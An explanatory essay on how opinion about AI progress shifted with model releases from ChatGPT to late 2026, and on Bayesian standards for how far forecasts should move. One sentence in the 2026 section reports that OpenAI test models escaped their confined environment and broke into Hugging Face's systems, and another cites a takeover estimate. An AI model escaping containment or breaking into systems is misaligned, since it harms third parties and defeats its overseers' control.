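# Why Public and Expert Judgments of AI Progress Swing with Each Model Release

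## What is being judged when people say AI is speeding up or stalling?

Opinion about the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) often changes when a company releases a prominent new model. People claim that progress has stopped after a weak release, and they move up their forecasts of when machines will match humans at most mental work after a strong one. Safety researchers and governments base plans on these judgments, so it matters how well the judgments fit the evidence.

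Two episodes fifteen months apart show how much judgments of AI progress can change. In August 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched GPT-5. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said using it was like talking to "a PhD-level expert in any topic", Fortune (2025) reported. Krietzberg (2025), in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, saw "more of an incremental update", and in the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5* an AI professor asked whether AI had plateaued. By late November 2026 the worry was instead that AI was moving too fast. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, described "a quieter sense of panic" among AI researchers and safety experts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that research at OpenAI's rival Anthropic was moving at twice its former pace. Then Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used one of the company's models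 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which many people considered the greatest unsolved problem in mathematics. In VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), Carl Franzen wrote that "the threshold has clearly been crossed".

People first said AI was slowing down and later said it was speeding up, but they were partly judging different things. Many of GPT-5's critics were comparing a product with its advertising, while the alarm in November grew out of a mathematical proof and an estimate of research speed inside one company.

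### Launch dates and what comes before them

A model release is a developer's public launch of a new AI model. Before the release, the company trains and tests the model, often has its own staff use it, and decides when customers can have it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company, and when it reaches widely used products. Legal, regulatory or strategic reasons can delay the second date.

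The gap can be long enough that the same model makes news twice. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024, with results far beyond what people had expected. Customers waited until the following spring, and the forecaster Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, remembers the rollout as slow and underwhelming compared with the demonstration. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that Meta delayed its Muse model for months. Alpöge's proof came from a model that Anthropic had not yet released, so the alarm came before the launch. An outsider who sees no new model for half a year cannot tell whether the company has nothing better or is holding something back.

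Launches have also become far more frequent. GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, based on the dates in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. Lesser versions came out in between, so these gaps overstate the wait between launches. OpenAI and Anthropic together launched a major model every 73 days on average in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026, according to *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Between the start of 2026 and 22 September, the two companies launched 14 models and ten Chinese developers launched at least 28, or about one every six days overall, not counting Google, Meta or xAI.

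Launches also cluster. Sarma and colleagues note that four companies released major models within 25 days in November and December 2025, and each model briefly took top places on capability tests before the next overtook it. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all launched models between Tuesday and Thursday. IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), relaying the broadcaster CNBC, quotes the head of an AI start-up on the "model fatigue" this causes. Software teams seem to keep up, however. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports a model half-life of six weeks, based on data from the web-hosting company Vercel.

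Some of these launches reveal little new about what AI can do. Last Week in AI (2026) lists five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in eight days of late September, and describes them as mid-tier and cheaper models sold largely on price. The shorter gaps between launches also limit how much progress each one can show. People who tried GPT-4 in 2023 were seeing almost three years of work since GPT-3. A model released 19 days after its predecessor will usually be a small step, even when the field as a whole is moving very fast.

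### Four meanings of progress

When people argue about AI progress, they may mean benchmark scores, usefulness in real work, the speed of improvement, or the distance to artificial general intelligence. The same model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as repairing software faults or answering doctoral-level science questions, on which researchers score successive models. Anyone can repeat the test and compare the numbers. Wildeford points out that benchmarks work best for tasks with a clear right answer, which are also the tasks on which current training methods help most, so scores can make a model look more capable than it is. The answers may also have been in the model's training data. The usual alternative is impression-based judgments, which practitioners call "vibes" and which people form by using a model, watching a launch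 or reading other people's reactions. These judgments can capture things that no test measures, such as how a model handles a messy request, but two testers may reach opposite verdicts.

Usefulness depends heavily on reliability. Suppose a job takes twenty steps and one bad step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, finishes about 36% of such jobs. At 99% per step it finishes about 82%. The second model looks slightly better on a test of single steps, but it finishes more than twice as many jobs, enough to make it useful at work when the first is not. Something similar seems to have happened in November 2025. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison describes that month's Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as incremental improvements, yet says that with them coding agents (programs that let a model write and run code on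 its own) became "reliable enough to use on a day-to-day basis". A commentator quoted by Zvi in *GPT-5* proposed that each generation of GPT models had brought a smaller jump in raw capability than the last but a larger jump in utility. That is a conjecture without measurements to support it, but the arithmetic of reliability shows how it could be true.

The speed of progress is separate from the level a model has reached. A plateau claim, meaning a public claim that AI capabilities have stopped improving or are improving much more slowly, is about speed, so one disappointing score cannot establish it. Showing a slowdown requires comparing two rates, which takes at least three models and the time between them. It also requires choosing a unit. If models can handle one-hour tasks this year, two-hour tasks next year and four-hour tasks the year after, the annual gain in hours grows while the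 growth rate stays at one doubling a year, so one observer can honestly describe acceleration and another a steady trend. METR's estimate for Anthropic was also about speed, but only that of research inside one company, and METR gave a wide range, from a 30% speed-up to a tripling.

The distance to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people at most cognitive work, is the hardest of the four to judge because it depends on what is still missing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had long argued that models lack basic learning abilities that human workers have, and that this limits their value in real jobs. Yet on 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) forecast AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel's answer would have been "at least the better part of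 a decade". Patel reasons that much AI research consists of well-defined problems with checkable results, that current models have become extremely good at such problems in mathematics, and that automated research could then supply the missing abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) responds to a reader who uses AI at work every day and objected that "this is not what I am seeing at all", and largely accepts the reader's point about today's usefulness. Patel and the reader can therefore agree on what the tools currently do in an office and still differ by many years about AGI.

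The verdict on GPT-5 depended on which of the four meanings was used. Wildeford judged its scores a small step forward, level with or behind competitors on several tests. The mathematician Daniel Litt noticed no real improvement in mathematical work. Ordinary users gained a lot, because the roughly 98% who paid nothing for ChatGPT now got a better model that was simpler to use and made fewer things up. The speed of progress appeared to stay on its existing trend, and Wildeford kept his date for AGI at 2033.

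### What a forecast date means

The 2033 date is a median, the date by which a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated AI milestone will come, and a full one would ideally give a probability for every date. A forecaster can have a late median and still put a good deal of probability on much earlier years. The AI researcher Ege Erdil, for example, has a median of 2040 for full automation but gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI progress feeds on itself and produces systems more competent than any human expert.

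Such numbers come from both individuals and groups. A forecasting platform is a website, such as Metaculus, that combines many people's probability forecasts and scores them once the outcome is known. An expert panel is a group of specialists who answer forecasting questions repeatedly, so researchers can trace how the same people change their minds. One-off surveys can't show this, because answers may differ from one year to the next only because the respondents do. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how little experts agree. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of its members gave an 81% chance of AI solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%; AI solved one within a year.

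Comparing forecasts of AGI is harder still, because people use the term for different events. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Some forecasters reserve the label for systems that equal the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task, which is a much higher bar. Sarma and colleagues summarise work by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that measures models against the mental abilities of a well-educated adult, scoring GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. By that measure, GPT-5 was a large advance over GPT-4, even though it disappointed many people.

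The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the "full automation of labor". The 69-year gap is surprising because jobs are made of tasks. Sarma and colleagues attribute some of it to economic deployment, which they read the second question as requiring. They also list it among framing effects, where the phrasing of a question changes the answer. Under either explanation, a journalist who compared one group's 2047 with another group's 2116 could report a deep dispute where none existed.

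Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will first exist, and economists when it will change the economy. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster than wiring, so the lag for AI may be much shorter, but a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Forecasting platforms need criteria that somebody can check. This makes the target narrower and easier to hit, so their forecast dates are probably earlier as a result.

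Forecasts are easier to compare when they answer the same question. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) presents a conversation between Erdil and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's date of 2027 for superintelligence and Erdil's date of 2040 seem to put them thirteen years apart. But when both were asked about an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert, Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and Erdil at around 20%, and both regard that outcome as likely enough to need a serious plan. A revision, meaning the change between two dated forecasts, is likewise informative only if the same person or group forecast the same milestone both times. Patel's revision in November 2026 only just meets this condition, because the earlier figure is a recollection of what Patel would "probably" have said.

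### Who is judging

Opinion about AI comes from several groups with different information and different reasons to speak. Most of the public knows AI through free products and headlines. Wildeford doubts that typical users can still tell a good model from a great one, since either can handle what they ask. Commentators write within hours of a launch, often before anyone has used the model for serious work. Specialists know their own fields well, so a mathematician notices the mathematics and a programmer notices whether the code runs. Forecasters make numerical predictions about specific events and can be shown to be wrong. Investors bet on profits, which depend on interest rates and competition as well as on what the models can do.

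The judgments of these groups can diverge, as they did in November 2026. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", and the post drew more than 8 million views in half a day, with alarmed replies from prominent commentators on the American left and right. Lichtenberg compares this with a sell-off in the same week that erased the Nasdaq share index's entire gain for 2026 and was followed by a rebound. Share prices may have moved for reasons other than the mathematics, since the business news of those days included Anthropic's stock-market listing and the resignation and return of Nvidia's chief executive. One week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035, according to the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026).

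## How did opinion move from ChatGPT to the end of 2026?

Any history of opinion about AI relies heavily on people who publish within days of a launch, mostly columnists, bloggers and company executives. They are not a representative sample of the public or of AI researchers. Someone who finds a new model about as good as expected has little reason to write about it, so the published record probably makes opinion look more volatile than it was. Release dates are certain, but estimates of how long a mood lasted are rough, because claims that progress had stalled often appeared at the same time as alarm about AI.

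### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Most people had never used anything like it, but the technology was not new. The journalist Garrison Lovely points out in his newsletter, Obsolete, that the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, and that OpenAI had released InstructGPT, an earlier model that could follow instructions, ten months before. OpenAI also had a much more capable model that was still unreleased. The astonishment that winter was partly a late reaction to earlier progress.

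That more capable model, GPT-4, came out on 14 March 2023. Lovely thinks it mattered more to insiders than ChatGPT had, because GPT-3.5 had been a proof of concept and companies could build products on GPT-4. An open letter that month, signed by Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and others, called for a six-month pause in frontier AI research. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, began to warn in public that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. They had worked on neural networks for decades, so novelty alone doesn't explain why they spoke up when they did. At the end of May, hundreds of researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies endorsed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

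It is hard to say when this alarm ended, and doubts about progress never went away for long. In August 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked an OpenAI model for earlier times AI had supposedly hit a wall, and it listed many.

### The scaling wall and o3

The best-sourced of these plateau claims came in November 2024. Within about a week, three news organisations reported trouble with pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Each generation of models had used more computing power and text than the last, and each had been much better. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* collects the reports. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next model, Orion, had improved on its predecessor far less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, according to employees who had used or tested it. Reuters' *OpenAI, others seek new path to smarter AI*, published on 11 November, described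 unexpected delays in the pursuit of ever-bigger models. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a rival company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Bloomberg then reported similar difficulties at Google and Anthropic. Its story, which ran in India as NDTV's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, partly blamed a shortage of fresh, high-quality training data.

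Siegler, in *The AI Wall*, concluded that the pace of breakthroughs was slowing "Fast", though he hoped the plateau was temporary. Altman responded on X, "There is no wall". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said past experience made him think scaling would probably continue, but admitted that nobody could explain in theory why it should. Both Altman and Amodei had a financial interest in saying so, and Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars at the time. Platformer's view was that the reports seemed technically accurate but were easy to misread.

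The misreading lasted less than six weeks, until OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 20 December. OpenAI's models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. François Chollet, who created the puzzles, wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating.

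The November reports may still have been right about pre-training. o3's gains came from a different kind of training and from more computing when answering, which was consistent with what Sutskever had said. But they contradicted many readers' inference that AI was slowing down because pre-training was giving smaller returns. The excitement over o3 should also be discounted somewhat, because the model had trained on the puzzles' public training set, the higher score was very expensive, and the version OpenAI released on 16 April 2025 was not the one ARC Prize had tested. Lovely calls the announcement a "mini-GPT-4 moment" and thinks OpenAI would have been more justified in naming this model GPT-5 than the one that eventually got the name.

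### DeepSeek, and then GPT-5

Opinion began to shift again on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone could download. A week later, technology shares lost about a trillion dollars. The panic was mostly about whether China had caught up and whether good models had become cheap to build, and much less about how fast the field was moving. Mowshowitz judged R1 an ordinary good model, well behind the best American ones, and blamed the reaction partly on a misleading story that it had cost only six million dollars. By August he was using "DeepSeek moment" to mean an overreaction, and DeepSeek still hadn't released a successor.

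Expectations about AI differed widely in the spring of 2025. In April a group that included Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. The same month, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued that AGI was three decades away. In June Patel published an essay explaining why he thought AGI was not "right around the corner".

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. In February, Altman had promised a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, as Tangermann noted in Futurism (*Evidence Grows That GPT-5 Is a Bit of a Dud*). Disappointment set in within days. More than 4,000 people signed a petition asking OpenAI to bring back an older model whose manner they preferred. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Kieran Klassen, a developer, thought GPT-5 was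 very good but more like a model from a year earlier. Articles in New Scientist, the New Yorker and the Financial Times raised the possibility that progress was slowing or had stopped.

In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport (2025) asked whether current AI was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". He repeated the account from November 2024 that pre-training had stopped producing large leaps, so companies had turned to post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. He compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. On this view, post-training would improve products but produce no more leaps in general ability. Newport also quoted Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, who called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming" and said that few companies found 2025's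 models much more useful than 2024's.

*GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism* (Karpf, 2025) was more careful about the technology. Karpf criticized the sales pitch to investors, who had paid for the promise that the pace of change would continue, and wrote that GPT-5 "blew no one's mind". He suggested that what had looked like exponential growth was the steep part of an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then slows again. An S-curve is a reasonable guess about almost any technology, but its early part looks the same as an exponential. Karpf also predicted that critics would compare GPT-5 with what its boosters had promised, while boosters would compare it with GPT-4.

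The rebuttals largely took that form. Mowshowitz described the launch as a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment", in which a botched rollout made a good set of models look like a failure. He quoted Dean Ball, a policy writer, who thought that models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Lovely argued that people were comparing GPT-5 with rivals a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. Wildeford saw no reason to change his predicted date for AGI. But Lovely conceded that GPT-5 might represent a relative slowdown, and Mowshowitz that progress could still stall before AGI. He was scornful only of people who had thought AGI might come at any time and a month later were sure it would not.

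Press coverage exaggerated the disagreement in at least one case. The Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, saying it made sense for people to focus on applications more than on abstract ideas like AGI. It left out his next sentence, in which he said the technology was still advancing very rapidly. The newspaper restored the sentence after Brundage complained, but most readers had probably already seen the short version.

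### Programmers change their minds

Disappointment with GPT-5 lasted until about the start of 2026 among programmers, and longer elsewhere. It ended because of models that attracted much less attention at launch than GPT-5 had. OpenAI announced GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, OpenAI released a specialised coding model on 19 November, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November.

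Simon Willison's blog shows how slowly the verdict formed. Willison tests each new model, as a running joke, by asking it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and on 13 November he thought GPT-5.1's drawings looked like a step backwards from GPT-5's. On the day Opus 4.5 came out, he wrote about how difficult it had become to evaluate new models. He did not call the new models an inflection point until 4 January 2026, after a holiday spent trying them on real projects.

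Others took until February to report the improvement. In the middle of that month Paul Ford, who once ran a software firm, wrote in the New York Times that Anthropic's coding tool had suddenly improved a lot in November. On 26 February Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He had told Patel the previous October that AGI was still a decade away. The two statements are compatible because programming is only one kind of work. Max Woolf, a self-described sceptic of coding agents, also wrote in February that Opus 4.5 was an order of magnitude better than models released just months before it, and complained that nobody could say so in public without sounding like a promoter.

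By May, November had become the accepted turning point. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) treats it as one and quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 and realised it only afterwards. Fowler names OpenAI's November model as GPT-5.2, as Willison had in January, but GPT-5.2 came out in December, and Willison's later accounts name GPT-5.1. This small error shows that people can be sure they noticed a jump without being sure which release caused it.

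I trust these reports more than the verdicts on GPT-5 because most are based on weeks of work and some come from people who had expected to be unimpressed.

 They still come from one profession, and even inside it the enthusiasm was uneven: Ford wrote that the people he loves hate the technology.

Outside programming, the autumn's doubts continued. On 25 November, the day after Opus 4.5 came out, Sutskever said on Patel's podcast that the age of scaling was over. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he dated that age from 2020 to 2025 and expected a new age of research to follow. A week later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was "moderately bearish in the short term" and "explosively bullish in the long term".

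### Alarm and fatigue in 2026

Alarm returned in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that hardly anyone could use. Anthropic said it was too dangerous to release because it could find security flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that refused security work, in June, and that three days later the US government placed it under export controls that in effect banned it. Customers got it back on 1 July. Willison counts Fable 5 as the second inflection point, after the one in November 2025, because a user could give it a goal and the right tools and it would keep trying until it solved the problem.

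His third, in September and October, came from models that could build three-dimensional scenes and enjoyable games. On 25 September Willison reassured a conference audience that designing a fun game still took a human. Anthropic had released the model that would change his mind, Claude Opus 5.5, three days earlier. By 20 October it had spent 12 hours play-testing and rebalancing a dull strategy game of his, and he found the result deeply entertaining.

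OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it a "generational leap" and said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Fried also describes considerable concern that AI was developing faster than society could adjust. That concern had grown since July, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their confined environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In the week of the release, CNBC also found people complaining of "model fatigue", so the news covered both boredom with launches and fear of the technology.

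In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), specialists in Australia disputed Brockman's claim. Marcus disputed it too, but he was much kinder to Astra than he had been to GPT-5. On launch day, his *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) called the model "pretty impressive" and noted several reports that it was a genuine advance. He also felt vindicated, because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra built such models while solving puzzles. He expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks, and pointed out that enthusiasts had received early access while sceptics had not. Marcus changed his verdict on the product but kept his theory, which was easier because he could count Astra as evidence for it.

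Mathematicians had begun to change their assessments before Astra came out. Daniel Litt had noticed no real improvement in mathematics from GPT-5, but in *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), published on 1 September, he found some of the newer results impressive, including an AI's unaided solution of a well-known geometry problem about points one unit apart. He still thought models were weak at building theories and choosing which questions to ask. By 17 September, Patel (2026) was discussing an "explosion of maths progress" with an OpenAI researcher in *Noam Brown*.

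Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9th and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th. Willison was getting so much done with Fable 5.2 that he wondered whether it was a fourth inflection point, but after two weeks he couldn't decide between that and "just another incremental improvement". He thought Gemini 4 Neon might be in the same class as Fable, and by then he expected that of any leading model.

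The strongest warnings in November 2026 were about what AI would do to AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, saw a one-in-three chance within a year of superintelligence able to overthrow the government, unless there was a slowdown. In August 2025, Lovely had written that another shock on the scale of GPT-4 was unlikely until AI could automate its own development. The November alarm fits that prediction fairly well, since it had little to do with any product launch.

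### Patel and Erdil in November 2026

On 13 November, Patel announced a change of mind, which Patel dated to the previous three months. Patel now thought AI was at most a couple of years, and possibly only a couple of months, from matching the best human AI researchers. This is the best-documented change of mind of the period, because Patel had publicly argued the other side for a year and a half.

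Much of the shift in opinion came from AI's progress in mathematics. According to Patel, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition in 2024, and won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026 they first solved open problems that perhaps nobody had seriously tried, and then an OpenAI system solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. Companies also reported rapid progress in their own work. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

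The biggest change was in what Patel concluded from models' success on problems with checkable answers. In December 2025, Patel was puzzled that some people expected AGI soon but also had high hopes for training models on such problems. Patel thought this laborious training would be pointless if a machine that learned as flexibly as a person were close. By November 2026, Patel believed models could automate AI research without learning that flexibly.

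The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. A mathematician wants to understand why something is true, while an AI company mainly wants a method that works. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes people could have invented two years earlier. The example supports the claim that persistent search through known ideas can succeed, but it is one case, picked in hindsight. Patel's forecast depends mainly on how much of AI research resembles it.

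Erdil, by now a researcher at Google DeepMind, changed his forecast less in response to the same year. According to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), he and Besiroglu expected AGI in 2045 or later in the April 2025 episode. In November 2026, his median for full automation was 2040, which is at least five years earlier if AGI and full automation are close enough to compare.

When Patel hosted Erdil and Kokotajlo on 27 November, Erdil attributed most of the disagreement to one mechanism, the "software-only singularity". Better AI would do AI research more efficiently with the same chips and data, and so produce still better AI. This loop would run long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too thin for high confidence in this. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027,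 and that progress would then probably accelerate greatly. Erdil expected that AI in 2027 would be able to beat any video game on Steam and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.

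## How far should one release move a forecast?

Patel revised a great deal in three months of 2026, while Erdil's median date moved by perhaps five years in a year and a half. The size of these revisions doesn't show who responded better to the evidence. Overreaction means revising a forecast more than new evidence warrants, and underreaction means revising it less, so we need a standard for what the evidence warranted before we can call a swing an error. Probability theory provides such a standard, and part of it applies even when people disagree about what a model release meant.

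### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 75% is odds of 3. The rule is then:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2033, and a company then launches an impressive model. The forecaster thinks the launch had a 56% chance of happening if AGI is coming by then and a 44% chance if it isn't. The ratio is 1.27, so the odds rise from 1 to 1.27 and the probability from 50% to 56%. Moving to 75% would require a ratio of 3, and moving to 90% would require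 a ratio of 9.

Few launches reveal much about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2045, because people who expect either date will have predicted better models this year. The blogger Scott Alexander makes the general point in *Against learning from dramatic events* (2024), using pandemics that start with a laboratory leak. Suppose a person finds two theories equally plausible, one putting the chance of such a pandemic at 33% per decade and the other at 10%. A confirmed case shifts the balance to 76–24 in favour of the first theory, but raises the person's estimate for the next decade only from about 21% to 27.5%. A decade without one would instead lower the estimate from about 21% to 20%.

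Alexander makes exceptions for events that expose a flaw in a person's model of the world and for events the person had thought almost impossible. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is probably close to an exception, because a week earlier forecasters still expected it in 2035. But it is much stronger evidence about AI in mathematics than about AI in ordinary jobs.

Likelihood ratios multiply only when the evidence is independent. Five independent launches with a ratio of 1.27 each would take a forecaster from 50% to 77%. But the five models that OpenAI and Anthropic launched in eight days of September 2026 were mostly cheaper versions of existing technology, so it would be a mistake to count them as five separate signs of progress. Likewise, people who revised their forecasts when OpenAI demonstrated o3 had little reason to revise them again when customers got it months later.

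### Why good news has to be balanced by bad

If a forecaster follows Bayes' rule, today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If that average were higher, the forecaster would already have grounds to raise today's probability.

If the forecaster at 50% thinks an impressive launch and a poor one are equally likely, and an impressive launch would raise the forecast to 56%, a poor one must lower it to 44%. If the forecaster is instead 80% sure that the launch will be impressive, the two revisions can't be the same size, so an impressive launch that adds 2 points has to be balanced by a poor one that subtracts 8. If an impressive launch would still add 6 points, a poor one must lower the forecast to 26%.

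Anyone who would have brought their AGI date forward if GPT-5 had been a leap should have pushed it back, at least slightly, when it wasn't. Wildeford kept his date at 2033, which is coherent if GPT-5 was about as good as he had expected. A forecaster who counts every strong launch as evidence of rapid progress can't coherently blame every weak one on marketing.

The rule is about the average revision, though people often mistake it for a rule about direction. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* advises forecasters who sense which way they will revise next to revise now. That is right if they are sensing the average revision. But a forecaster who expects either a likely gain of 2 points or an unlikely loss of 8 has no reason to revise now if these average out to zero, even though the next revision will probably be upward.

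### A budget for changing one's mind

People normally have to agree on what the evidence meant before they can judge whether a forecast was revised by the right amount. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that needs only a person's successive probabilities for one yes-or-no event.

One way to measure how much a belief has moved is to square each revision and add up the squares. Uncertainty can be measured as p(1−p), where p is the probability the person assigns. It peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and falls to zero when the person is certain either way. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the expected sum of squared revisions equals the expected fall in p(1−p). So people who change their minds a lot should, on average, end up much less uncertain.

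If a belief goes from p to q, the squared revision minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p−1)(p−q). Since the average value of q must be p, this difference averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the result with two coin tosses. The probability that both land heads starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and the squared revision is 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, so the squared revisions add up to 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

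If a forecaster starts at 50%, the squares of their revisions should therefore add up to 0.25, on average, by the time the question is settled. For forty-eight monthly revisions of 5 points each, the sum is 0.12, which is within that amount. For forty-eight revisions of 15 points, it is 1.08, more than four times the expected 0.25. Because the revisions are squared, one revision of 20 points adds as much to the sum as a hundred revisions of 2 points.

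The budget also gives a rough size for the revision a typical release should cause. At their combined 2026 pace of one major launch every 18 days, OpenAI and Anthropic would launch about 200 models in ten years. If a question starts at 50%, takes ten years to settle, and is affected only by news from these launches, the typical revision (the square root of the average squared revision) should be about 3.5 percentage points per launch. At the 2023 rate of one launch every 73 days, it would be about 7 points. The average launch probably warrants a smaller revision than these figures, because mathematical proofs, safety incidents and research inside the companies also supply news. Some launches will warrant much larger revisions than the average, so most must warrant almost none.

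The budget is an average, so a single forecaster can exceed it by bad luck. Someone who receives misleading evidence, believes it to the right degree and then receives a correction has moved a lot without making a mistake. Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much movement would be suspicious in a single forecast history that starts at 50%. Their simplest proof shows that a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 5, and better proofs lower that threshold to 2.69 and then 2.07. Based on numerical work, they believe the true threshold is nearer 1.31. These thresholds apply to evidence that arrives in any pattern. If the evidence is a steady stream of noisy signals, each with a 75% chance of pointing the right way, the threshold is only about 0.65. The forecaster with 1.08 would look very unusual with ordinary evidence of this kind, but an outsider couldn't rule out rational revision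 without knowing what kind of evidence the forecaster was receiving.

One of their examples shows how a rational belief can swing back and forth. Two politicians take turns in front of the press, and the speaker has a 25% chance each turn of making a gaffe and losing the election. Whoever speaks next has about a 43% chance of winning, which rises to 57% if the turn passes safely. An observer's belief should therefore swing by 14 points after every uneventful turn. But the chance of 48 such swings in a row is about one in a million. Large swings make sense only when each piece of news had a real chance of settling the question, and few model releases could have settled when AGI will arrive.

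Repeated swings between the same two forecasts can be suspicious even when each revision is modest. A reader commenting on *Predictable updating about AI risk*, an essay discussed below, describes someone who goes from 20% to 30% and back ten times. A rational person at 20% has at most a two-thirds chance of ever reaching 30%, and at 30% has at most a seven-eighths chance of ever returning to 20%. The probability of ten full cycles is therefore below half a percent. Yet the squared revisions add up to only 0.20, compared with an expected total of at most 0.16 for a rational person starting at 20%, so the Augenblick–Rabin test would give only weak evidence of a problem.

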